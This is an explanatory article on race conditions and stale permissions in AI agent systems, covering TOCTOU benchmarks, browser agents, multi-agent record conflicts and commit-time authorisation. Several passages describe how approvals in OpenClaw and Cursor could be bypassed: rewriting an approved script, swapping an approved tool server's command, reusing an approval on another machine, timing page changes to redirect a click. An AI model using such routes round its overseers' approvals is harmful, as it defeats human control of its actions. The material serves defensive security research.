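# Race conditions and stale permissions when many AI agents share authority

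## How many agents come to act under one grant

A race condition is a flaw in which a system's result depends on the uncontrolled order or timing of events. A stale permission is one that an agent or a service still treats as valid after someone has changed or withdrawn it. Programmers have dealt with both for decades in operating systems, databases and payment systems. Both now occur in AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by repeatedly reading what they have so far, calling a tool such as a file editor or a payment service, and using the result to decide on the next step. A person who gives such a system a task often grants permission once, and the system may then use that permission many times, from many places, over hours or days.

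An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text the model has in front of it) and sequence of tool calls. A grant is the permission a person or organisation gives for a task, with limits on actions, amount and time. An instance presents a credential, usually a token or key, to show a service that it holds a grant. Delegation means passing part of a grant to another agent. Grants exist to limit effects, which are significant changes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a database write.

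### From one permission to many agents

Even a single model instance can take several actions at once under one grant. The model can request several tool calls in one step, and the software around it may run them in parallel, so the second call begins before the first has returned a result.

An instance can also split its task among subagents, which are further instances that each do part of the work and report back. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor among the coding tools that run agents in parallel, along with Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, at Anthropic, describes running 16 agents on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler.

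Copies of an agent can inherit its permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team of others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates start in the lead's permission mode, except for one mode that they do not inherit. If the lead runs with permission checks off, so does every teammate. The user can change a teammate's mode after launch but cannot set it beforehand. When the feature is on, the model may form a team without being asked, and the team launches without the user's confirmation. Permission prompts still go to the user, and a teammate cannot approve another teammate's action on the user's behalf.

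Several sessions can also run on one account without having started one another. Claude Code's routines are saved prompts that run on a schedule, on a call from another program or on an event in a code repository. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* explains that these runs do not pause for approval and by default include all of the user's connectors, the links to outside services such as Slack or Google Drive. Anything a routine does through these connectors appears under the user's name. Each matching event starts its own session, so two updates to one proposed code change produce two independent sessions. Many people can also share one account. In Slack channels, according to Anthropic's *agent identity* page, Claude normally acts through service accounts that an owner in the organisation sets up. When a tool receives a request from such an account, the account alone does not identify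 which colleague asked.

Agents may also use the same grant again later. For example, an agent may queue a message for the next morning, relying on a permission it checked today. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) lists replanning after an ambiguous reply, retrying after a timeout, delegating, using concurrent workers and resuming after a crash, any of which may produce another authorisation request for something the user approved once.

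### The grant and the credential

A service that verifies a credential can confirm that the right issuer produced it, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that the action may still not be authorised, because authority also depends on state outside the individual credential. Another agent may already have spent the full amount, an earlier attempt at the same action may have succeeded, or the owner may have revoked the grant. Any of these can happen without changing the credential.

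In one example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each of them to buy one, so together they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. A single agent can also buy two items if its first order goes through but the shop's reply times out, and the agent orders again. A shop that checks each request separately has no reason to refuse any of these orders.

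Zhou and Zhang argue this without an experiment, but one such case is enough to show that a credential can still be valid when its grant is no longer live. Shortening a credential's life reduces the time in which this can happen. Limiting each credential to a single use helps less than it seems to. In the failure that *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* describes, every token works exactly once, but the system issues a fresh token for a transfer that has already succeeded.

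Other surveys make the same distinction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from the user through the deploying organisation, the lead agent and its subagents to the tool. They note that an agent may hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for a specific request. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, describes tokens that last longer than the consent behind them and agents that reuse permission for one operation to perform another. It found almost no work on retiring a token when its authority lapses.

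The missing facts therefore have to be recorded outside the credential, and Zhou and Zhang name several ways to do this. A reservation sets aside part of a limit for one named operation before it runs, so that no other agent can use that part. An idempotency key is an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that a service can recognise a repeated request and act only once. They also want each operation to carry the epoch of the grant that authorised it, which is a version number that goes up whenever the owner changes or withdraws the grant. A fence is a rule that refuses requests carrying an old epoch. It has to be applied at the enforcing service, which produces the effect and is the last component that can refuse it. Many papers call this service the sink.

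### The check and the commit

An agent usually checks a permission well before it acts. The action commits when its effect becomes durable and nobody can withhold it any longer. If the permission changes between the check and the commit, and the action goes ahead as though it hadn't, the system has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

The standard account, Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), describes a Unix program that runs with an administrator's full powers but has to save data to an ordinary user's file. To stay within the user's rights, the program first calls `access`, which checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name, say `/tmp/X`. Then it calls `open` on that name and writes. Between the two calls, the user deletes `/tmp/X` and replaces it with a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program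 opens the password file, whose permissions it never checked, and the user can now write to it. Several versions of `xterm`, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions that must both hold for a race condition to be exploitable. The programming condition is that the program leaves an interval between two steps, and the second step relies on the first. The environmental condition is that an attacker can use that interval to change what the first step established. With agents, the change may come without any attack, from a colleague who withdraws an approval or from another instance working under the same grant.

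Suppose a software company lets two agent instances, A and B, publish its next release once the owner has approved it. The approval is a record whose version number goes up each time the record changes.

| Time | Step | Approval record | What A's context holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The owner approves the release | approved, version 7 | nothing yet |
| 10:00:05 | A reads the approval and starts on the release notes | approved, version 7 | approved, version 7 |
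| 10:00:20 | The owner hears of a serious bug and withdraws the approval | withdrawn, version 8 | approved, version 7 |
| 10:00:25 | B reads the record and stops | withdrawn, version 8 | approved, version 7 |
| 10:00:40 | A sends a publish request with a valid credential, and the service publishes | withdrawn, version 8 | approved, version 7 |

The fault lies in the order of the steps, so no row looks wrong by itself. A checked before acting, the owner withdrew the approval 20 seconds before publication, B obeyed, and the service received a valid credential from an instance with the right to publish. If A read the record again just before publishing, the interval between checking and publishing would shrink from 35 seconds to perhaps one, but the owner could still withdraw the approval within that second.

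Closing the interval takes an operation that is atomic, meaning that it happens as one indivisible step with no room for anything else in the middle. The classic one is compare-and-swap, which processors provide as an instruction. It takes a location in memory, the value the program expects to find there and a new value. It writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one, and it reports whether it did so. In the example, A's request becomes "publish if the approval is still at version 7". If the approval and the release sit in the same database row, one statement does it:

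```
UPDATE releases SET published = true
WHERE id = 'next' AND approval_version = 7
```

At 10:00:40 the database finds version 8, changes nothing and reports that no row matched. A has to read the record again and finds the approval gone. Even if the owner and A act at the same instant, the database puts one before the other, so either the withdrawal is too late or the service refuses the release. The comparison uses a version number rather than the word "approved" because the owner might withdraw the approval and later approve a different build. The word would then match again, although the approval that A read no longer exists.

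Web services and databases offer the same operation under other names. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites the `If-Match` header of web requests, the `resourceVersion` field in Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a cluster of machines) and the conditional writes of Amazon's DynamoDB database. According to the 2014 web standard that Fielding edited, such conditions on writes are meant to prevent "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work.

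Zheng and colleagues also compared atomic checks with separate ones by running sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a role, on a PostgreSQL database and forcing a change between the check and the write. A separate check followed by a write produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check, so a separate check gives no protection once a change lands in that gap. Each atomic check produced no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted decisions. The 45.5% figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers caused the race on purpose.

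In the same experiment, unsafe writes reappeared in 4.9% of decisions when the model had to write the expected version number into its own request. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the record had just advanced to that number. When the runtime, the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls, kept the number from the original read, no unsafe writes got through.

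Version checks can block safe actions, because any edit to the record raises the version number. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the runtime's version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a concurrent change. A check of the safety conditions ("approved, and not yet published") blocked none of these, but it missed all five extra hazards that its conditions did not cover.

An atomic check also needs the approval to be visible where the write happens. If the approval is stored in one system and the release in another, the two systems must coordinate to make the comparison atomic. The check protects only the effects that pass through it, so full protection requires complete mediation, meaning that every protected effect passes through the component that checks it. If A can also copy files straight to the download server, those copies bypass the version comparison.

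Sharing a grant causes two other failures, overspending and revocation lag. Overspending happens when several instances each find enough left in a common allowance and together use more than it holds. Revocation lag is the time, or the number of actions, between withdrawing a permission and the last effect it still allows.

### What agents change

Ordinary programs that run side by side face all of these hazards, but the intervals are longer with agents. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model reasons for seconds to minutes while a tool finishes in milliseconds, so other agents may change the shared environment several times while the model reasons. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace. By comparison, Bishop and Dilger's attacker had to act between two successive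 calls in a running program.

Long intervals also make the usual fixes less effective. A database can lock a record during a transaction because the transaction ends in milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues tried locking on ten tasks in which agents competed for the same state. The agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other, 0.81 times per trial, and the whole run was only 1.04 times as fast as having them take turns. Letting agents run freely and restarting any that hit a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times the tokens. With no coordination, the agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials. A compare-and-swap on the permission doesn't hold a lock while the model runs, though a refusal can still waste the work done before the request.

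Agents also make their plans as they go. Lilienthal and Hong note that the classic defences against TOCTOU assume deterministic code with a well-defined path, which an engineer can study in advance. An agent's path depends on the prompt and on what each tool returns. Lyu and colleagues recorded a conflict between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty program image. Agent B had to create a "canary", a trial copy of one of those services for the next release. A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds B read the faulty image, at 6.1 seconds it built the canary from it, and at 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the good image. The two never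 wrote to the same object, so a rule giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped.

Agents also retry differently from conventional programs. A conventional program repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the service can discard the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout, changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools. If one shop doesn't respond, the agent may order from another, which has no matching identifier to show that the order is a duplicate. Revoking the grant then blocks further attempts but does not reveal whether the first order went through. Zhou and Zhang would record the item as possibly bought, and not return it to the allowance, until the first shop confirms the outcome.

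Finally, many copies of an agent share one grant, and they work at machine speed. Ten employees sharing a purchasing card could also overspend it, but they buy only a few things a day and have time to talk. Agent instances can try to use the same resource within the same second. In Anthropic's agent teams, teammates pick work from a shared task list, and the software locks a file during each claim so that two of them cannot take the same task. That lock protects only the list, so a payment service or release server that both teammates can call needs its own guard.

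## Files and web pages that change between an agent's check and its action

Even an agent working alone can act on an outdated check. The file race that Bishop and Dilger described in 1996 still occurs in the software around agents. Before version 2026.4.22, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw had a race between check and use (CVE-2026-44112) that could let a file write land outside its sandbox folder, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026).

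A patch can close a race between a check and an action when both steps are in ordinary code. A language model adds another delay, the time it takes to generate output between reading a file or web page and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong were the first to study these time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in agents, using a benchmark they call TOCTOU-Bench.

### Sixty-six everyday tasks

Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite with 97 tasks in four simulated environments: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite. Each task pairs a plain-language instruction with a correct sequence of tool calls. They kept 66 of the tasks. They removed those designed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and those with only one tool call, since a TOCTOU flaw needs a check and a later use.

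They then labelled each task by hand. A task counts as vulnerable if an earlier call reads a resource's state, a later call assumes that state still holds, and something could change it in between. Reading a calendar and then adding a meeting is a vulnerable pair, but the reverse order isn't, and neither are two reads or two calls on unrelated resources. By this rule, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

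In one task, the agent must find the Slack channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug and reply that it is in the meeting room. In the published log, the model first requests the list of channels. About 1.1 seconds after the list arrives, it requests the messages in four of them, which arrive in under a tenth of a second. The model takes another 0.8 seconds to request a reply in the channel called "random". By then its list of channels is almost two seconds old. If Alice has deleted her question or found the mug in the meantime, the agent still replies. An unnecessary reply about a mug does little harm, but an agent that reads an invoice and then pays it follows the same pattern.

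The labels mark places where a flaw could occur. Lilienthal and Hong did not change anything during a task to see whether the agent would go wrong, so the count of 56 vulnerable tasks does not measure how often agents do harm.

### Rewriting, monitoring and fusing

Lilienthal and Hong tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The one applied earliest is prompt rewriting, in which a model edits the user's request before the agent starts planning. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes an instruction to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the effect was small because the requests were already explicit and left the agent few choices. Rewriting also can't give the agent a tool it lacks. If the agent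 has separate tools for checking and opening a file, it will still check first and open afterwards, however the request is worded.

State integrity monitoring works while the agent plans. Despite its name, it tracks the order of tool calls and never compares the state of a file or message with an earlier state. For each environment, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify, from the tool descriptions, whether each ordered pair of tools could form a check followed by a use. They turned the dangerous pairs into a finite-state automaton, which changes state with each tool call. When the agent's next call would complete a dangerous pair, the monitor halts it and alerts the user.

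The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it worked from AgentDojo's correct sequences and 14% when it worked from the sequences the agent planned. On a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. Lilienthal and Hong explain that the monitor has only the tool descriptions, while they also used the request and the plan when labelling by hand.

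In a second log, the agent has to post the employees' hobbies on the company website. It reads Bob's inbox, opens a page on Eve's blog and posts a list of three people's hobbies. The monitor flags the pair "get webpage, post webpage", although the two calls involve different sites. It does not flag the inbox, even though the agent had been told the information would be there.

The last countermeasure, the tool fuser, replaces a flagged pair of tools with one tool that does both jobs. In the Slack environment, fusing cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Almost all of the original interval was the time the model took to read the first result and write the next call. A fused tool runs both steps in ordinary code, without waiting for the model.

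Fusing the check and the action can remove the window, but only if the service carries out both as one indivisible operation, like the conditional update that blocked the withdrawn release. Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused calls as atomic, yet a window of 0.07 seconds remained. A fused tool that makes two calls in a row still lets another process act between them. A separate monitor can't remove the window, however fast it is, because it finishes its check before the action begins.

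The fused tool also has to use what it reads. In the coffee mug run, the fuser combined listing the channels with sending the message, but the model had already chosen the channel and written the reply before the combined call ran. A fresh list of channels helps only if the code compares it with what the model relied on and refuses to send when they differ. Even then, the list would not show whether Alice's question was still there.

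With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average window shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which mark 55 of 66 plans (83%) as flawed. It does match the number of flaws the monitor would have caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, and eight is 12% of 66. If the figure counts only flaws that the monitor detected, both percentages omit most of the vulnerable runs.

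### Pages that change before the click

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers on the software layer that carries out agents' actions and found only two about TOCTOU flaws. Rashidi traces these flaws to the same root cause as permissions that outlive their task: a system checks something once and trusts it from then on. One of the two papers is Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other covers browser agents, for which the gap between check and action falls within a single step. The agent captures the page, takes several seconds to choose an action and then clicks, while the page keeps running its scripts.

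Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw by what an action refers to. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when

```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

A change to the page is harmless as long as the action still does what the agent intended. On the Forbes homepage, however, an advertisement loaded late and partly covered the area a user would click to continue reading, so a click planned a moment earlier could open the advertisement.

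Jiang and colleagues built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. They ran ten popular open-source agents on all fourteen.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
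| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed every case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine. The difference lay mainly in how the agents click: one that clicks at screen coordinates hits whatever is there when the click arrives, while one that names a page element either reaches that element or gets an error. Midscene reads the page's structure but still clicks by coordinates, and it failed the layout cases. Naming the element doesn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button is still the right button after the price has gone up.

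The researchers timed the changes on the test pages to expose the flaw, so the results show how susceptible the agents are but do not estimate how often ordinary browsing goes wrong. The failures also vary in severity. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, an agent failed by reporting a price that was a few seconds old. An expired password leads to a rejected login and perhaps repeated retries. Buying the $700 ticket spends money against the user's instructions.

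### A check just before the action

To reduce the risk, Jiang and colleagues added what they call pre-execution validation to a sample agent from OpenAI. While the model plans, two standard browser functions record changes to the page. One logs elements that appear, disappear or change their text or attributes, and the other logs elements that change size. Just before the click, the software checks these records and, if it finds any change, cancels the click and alerts the user.

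The agent failed all fourteen cases without this check, but adding it eliminated the failures in ten runs of each case. A line in the system prompt telling the agent to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, because the agent still chose its action from the old page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds of reasoning.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues calculated the chance that an attacker who controls the page could change it within that window. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the window lasts w seconds. An attacker who schedules one change at the best moment succeeds with probability w / (b − a), provided that w is less than b − a. With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, this comes to 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. Real delays are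 less regular than the model assumes, and the measured rates were lower. A change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the gap between check and action is impractical to exploit, which is reasonable for one user on one visit. But a page that thousands of agents visit gives its owner thousands of attempts, and about 0.2% of them would succeed.

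Jiang and colleagues expect the check to cause needless pauses because many sites constantly refresh advertisements and widgets. They measured the delay the check adds but not how often a harmless change would stop the agent. The check also covers only the copy of the page in the browser. If the airline raises the price on its server and the page has not refreshed, the records are empty and the click goes through. Only the airline's server can catch that, by refusing an order with an old price.

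To handle changes on the page itself, Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers offer an atomic operation similar to compare-and-swap. The agent would submit its click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Another proposal would let the browser freeze a small region of the page during the click. Browsers currently offer neither feature.

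### When a colleague makes the change

In the Google Sheets case, the change comes from people editing the same document, not from an attacker. The agent has to enter a value in a cell, and it fails if its entry conflicts with an update made before it submits. All ten agents failed.

Companies that run several agents on one set of records create the same situation. The blog post *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a support agent and an operations agent that share a ticket database, and an access-management agent that writes permissions to the same access list that a compliance agent is auditing. It works through a constructed example in which one agent pays refunds and another freezes accounts that look fraudulent:

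| Time | Agent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | Refund | Reads the account, finds it in order and starts on a $4,800 refund |
| 80 ms | Fraud | Flags the account and begins to write the freeze |
| 150 ms | Refund | Records the refund and triggers the payout |
| 200 ms | Fraud | The freeze reaches the account |

Both agents did their jobs, but the money has gone. The account ends up frozen, so it looks correct to anyone who checks it later. Tests that run one agent at a time will never produce this result.

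The post recommends making the check and the write atomic, but with these timings, that alone would not stop the payout. The freeze had not yet reached the account at 150 milliseconds, so a refund that required an unfrozen account would still go through, and the database would order the refund before the freeze. The fraud agent would also have to record its suspicion at 80 milliseconds by marking the account as under review in one short write, and the refund would have to go through only if that mark was absent.

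OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, accepted a proposal from the post's author to add a requirement on concurrent agents to its AI security verification standard. Before that, the standard covered the gap between approval and execution within one agent's workflow, but not two agents changing the same record.

*S-Bus* (2026) defines a race between two writers as a case where two agents read shared state at version v and both commit changes as though the version were still v, with no fresh read after the first commit. Suppose one agent adds a customer's new address to a ticket while another raises the ticket's priority. If each saves the whole ticket, the second save erases the address. An auditor can find such races in a log of reads and writes without judging whether the final ticket makes sense. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026)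 reproduced a similar lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

Khan also counted how often GPT-4o agents committed work based on shared state that had changed while they were generating that work. The rate was 1% on a plan-and-execute workload, 35% on triage and 100% on edit-and-review. Khan designed the first and last workloads to give extreme results, so the spread shows how strongly the rate depends on how the work overlaps.

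Khan prevented these errors by letting agents work freely and rejecting a commit if anything the agent had read had since changed. This added about 8% to the tokens on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking the shared state used up to 1.6 times the tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan's commit check added fewer tokens than restarting agents after a conflict did in tests by Lyu and colleagues, where restarts used 1.83 times the tokens. However, a conflict in those tests threw away an agent's whole task, whereas a rejected commit in Khan's setup wastes one round of generation.

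One variant of Khan's method skipped the check for agents that read the shared state but didn't write to it, and 3% of the triage work was still stale without any warning. This variant would skip the check for an agent that reads a ticket and then emails the customer, because the database records only a read, even though the email is the effect that matters.

Zheng and colleagues tested chance collisions between agents and other writers by having sixteen processes change records while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before writing. When nine in ten of the changes were harmful, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe. A separate check just before the write kept the rate at or below 0.2% across all the settings they timed, although the same check had been useless when the researchers forced a change between the check and the write. Both this rate and the browser study's 0.2% to 0.3% are low because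 a change rarely happens to land in a very short interval. On a shared record with 5,000 writes a day, 0.2% would still mean ten unsafe writes.

Even a single database statement can miss a change if it depends on another table. In a further test, one process ran a statement that deleted a file only if nothing referred to it, while another process added a reference. The statement deleted the file in all 100 trials in which the two overlapped, because it used a snapshot taken before the new reference was committed. When both processes first had to lock the file's row, none of the 100 trials went wrong, and the median deletion time rose only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. A lock this brief avoids the problem of agents holding locks while they think. The same locking method would suit a rule that an agent may close a ticket only if no colleague has opened a subtask on it.

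Lyu and colleagues instead notify an agent when another agent changes something it has read. The notified agent then judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. On their ten contested tasks, this method kept correctness within 5% of having the agents take turns, while running 1.4 times as fast and using 1.15 times the tokens. With a cheap model, notified agents misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials. The method also relies on undoing writes that took effect in the wrong order, so every tool must register a way to reverse what it does. Some actions, such as a $4,800 payout to a fraudster, have no obvious reversal.

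The wording of a service's refusal affects what an agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 refusals in which no retry could be safe. When the message said only that the version had changed, and the models reread the state from a copy of the database that could be out of date, they retried the same action 48.2% of the time. The rate was 26.6% when they got the current state from the main database. It fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and the value found.

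## Approvals withdrawn or changed before the action is carried out

An approval can fail even when the file, page or record it concerns stays the same. The owner may withdraw it before the agent acts, or the agent may do something slightly different from what the owner approved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) documents both problems in released products and proposes a check by the enforcing service at the moment of commit.

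### Seventeen fixed flaws

Santos-Grueiro searched the security advisories (notices of flaws and the versions that fix them) of OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code for ones that named a fixed version, an approval or standing policy, and a lasting effect outside what the approval or policy covered. Seventeen qualified, thirteen for OpenClaw and two each for Cursor and Claude Code.

In twelve of the seventeen, the approval never covered what the product executed, so nothing had to change between approval and execution. OpenClaw, for example, can run commands on several machines through one gateway. An approval to run a command didn't record which machine it was for, so someone could reuse it on another, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026). Version 2026.2.23 stores the machine's identity with the approval and rejects the command on any other machine.

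In the remaining five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed. A caller could obtain approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new contents under the old approval, because the command had not changed. The first fix, on 7 March 2026, tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) records that a review on 8 March found the flaw remained for two JavaScript tools, Bun and Deno. A complete fix followed on 9 March.

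The gap between approval and use can last much longer than a few seconds. Check Point Research found that Cursor recognised an approved tool server only by its name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace its command at any later time. Cursor would then run the new command without asking again.

Only one of the seventeen advisories concerns a change to the permission itself. If an operator tightened the policy after OpenClaw had queued an action, OpenClaw would still deliver the action without checking the policy again. GitHub's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) describes the fix, a policy check at delivery. A shorter gap remains between delivery and when the receiving machine runs the action.

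Vendors classified four of the five advisories as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws, but none of the other twelve. The two groups need different remedies. An atomic check closes the gap between checking an approval and acting on it, but it would not have helped when the approval never recorded which machine it applied to. The advisories can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because most come from one product and Santos-Grueiro selected them for this kind of failure.

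Most of the fixes add a check of one fact, such as a script's contents or a machine's identity. Agent frameworks also cover only part of the problem. Santos-Grueiro found that OpenAI's Agents SDK ties an approval to one tool call and its arguments. LangChain, a framework for building agents, matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither LangChain nor OpenHands rechecks the approval policy or the outside world when the tool runs.

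### An unchanged build with a revoked approval

Suppose an owner approves the deployment of a software build, an agent prepares the request, and the owner then revokes the approval without changing the build. If the deployment service checks only that the build's version matches the one in the request, it will still deploy the build, because revoking the approval doesn't change the build's version. The conditional update in the earlier release example worked because its version number belonged to the approval record.

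Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held tickets. Five models prepared changes to a ticket, and then the approval changed while the ticket stayed at version 7. The test had 300 runs, 15 for each combination of case and defence. An `If-Match` condition on the ticket's version let every unauthorised change through. Rereading both services just before the write stopped the changes whose approval had already gone, but none of those where the owner withdrew the approval after the reread.

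### Combining evidence from two approvals

A service could instead check separately whether there is a live permission, whether the ticket is at the version the approver saw, and whether the permission covers the requested change. Santos-Grueiro constructed a case in which a request passes all three checks without a valid approval.

An approver gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8, and an approver gives approval 4 for the same change to the new version. Later, someone revokes approval 4.

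| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket version it was given for | 7 | 8 |
| Permission | live | revoked |
| Does its version match the ticket now? | no | yes |

No live approval covers the change to version 8, because approval 3 was for an earlier state of the ticket and approval 4 is no longer in force. But when the agent presents the permission from approval 3 and the version claim from approval 4, a checklist that examines them separately accepts the change, since both claims are genuine and still hold.

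Santos-Grueiro calls this pooling. None of the seventeen advisories involves it, and it has appeared only in constructed tests. It could plausibly arise when several agents share a task, because a lead agent might collect evidence from subagents that each saw a different approval.

### One complete justification

To rule out pooling, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation (CTA), which accepts or rejects the evidence for an action as a whole. There are five kinds of evidence, shown here with the deployment as an example:

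| Evidence | What must hold at commit | In the deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | The permission is live | The owner has not revoked the approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still true | The build is still at the approved version |
| Dependency | The steps this action relies on are ready | The required review is complete |
| Binding | The evidence is for exactly this effect | The approval names this build and this server |
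| Path | The run or branch making the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled the agent's branch |

A policy lists the kinds that each effect needs, always including a grant and a binding. The evidence consists of signed claims, each from the system that owns the fact in question. A candidate is a set of claims offered together as one justification for one effect. The difference between a checklist and CTA lies in the order of the conditions:

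```
Checklist:  for every required kind of evidence,
            some candidate has a valid claim of that kind

CTA:        some single candidate has valid claims
            of every required kind
```

In the ticket example, the checklist's condition is true and CTA's is false. The issuer signs each claim together with its candidate's identifier to stop an agent from moving claims between candidates. One complete candidate is enough, so losing one approval doesn't block work that another approval covers. If approval 4 were still live, the change to version 8 could go ahead whatever happened to approval 3.

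Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, tries the candidates in order. For each one, it checks that the required claims are present and that their signatures are genuine. It then looks up the current state and compares the claims with the exact effect requested. If no candidate passes, CommitGate rejects the request and reports whether evidence was missing or no longer valid.

An approval that is valid at this stage may not stay valid, because the owner could revoke it before the request reaches the enforcing service. That service has to check the approval again in the same indivisible step as the write. In the Git version, the approval is a named pointer in the repository, like the production branch. One Git transaction checks both pointers and updates the branch only if neither has changed.

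Three small test services each ran four authorised and four unauthorised changes under each defence. Rechecking only the resource let 9 of the 12 unauthorised changes through. A conditional write that checked all the required facts stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorised changes, and adding CommitGate in front of it gave the same totals. A service that can check everything itself therefore doesn't need CommitGate for safety, though CommitGate does refuse changes earlier and give a clearer reason when evidence is missing.

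The choice of facts also determines how much harmless work the check blocks. When the claims in Santos-Grueiro's tests relied on a counter for the whole service, any unrelated edit invalidated them, and the service refused all nine harmless changes. When each claim covered only the facts relevant to its effect, all nine went through. CTA does not use up an approval, so a policy that allows an action only once must specify that limit and record when the approval is used.

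### Reserving authority from another service

When the approval and the resource have different owners, the ticket service can query the approval service to check whether an approval is still in effect, but the answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

CommitGate handles this with a reservation, a signed permission for one exact effect. The approval service issues it after checking the evidence. The reservation names the original grant, the policy version, the effect, the ticket's version and an expiry time, and its identifier works only once. The ticket service verifies the reservation and marks it as used in the same transaction as the change, without having to contact the approval service at that moment. In the 300-run test, this method stopped the unauthorised changes that the reread had missed, because the approval service did not issue a reservation once the owner had withdrawn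 the approval.

If the owner revokes the approval after the reservation has been issued, however, the change can still go through. Let τ be the lifetime of the reservation and ε the largest error of either service's clock. The latest time at which the ticket service can accept the reservation is then

```
τ + 2ε   after issue
```

The clock error counts twice because the approval service's clock may be fast, which sets the expiry up to ε too late, and the ticket service's clock may be slow, which makes it recognize the expiry up to another ε late. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds. In a scripted test that counted time in ticks, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12. After the owner revoked the approval at tick 11, the ticket service would still accept the reservation at tick 12, but not at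 tick 13.

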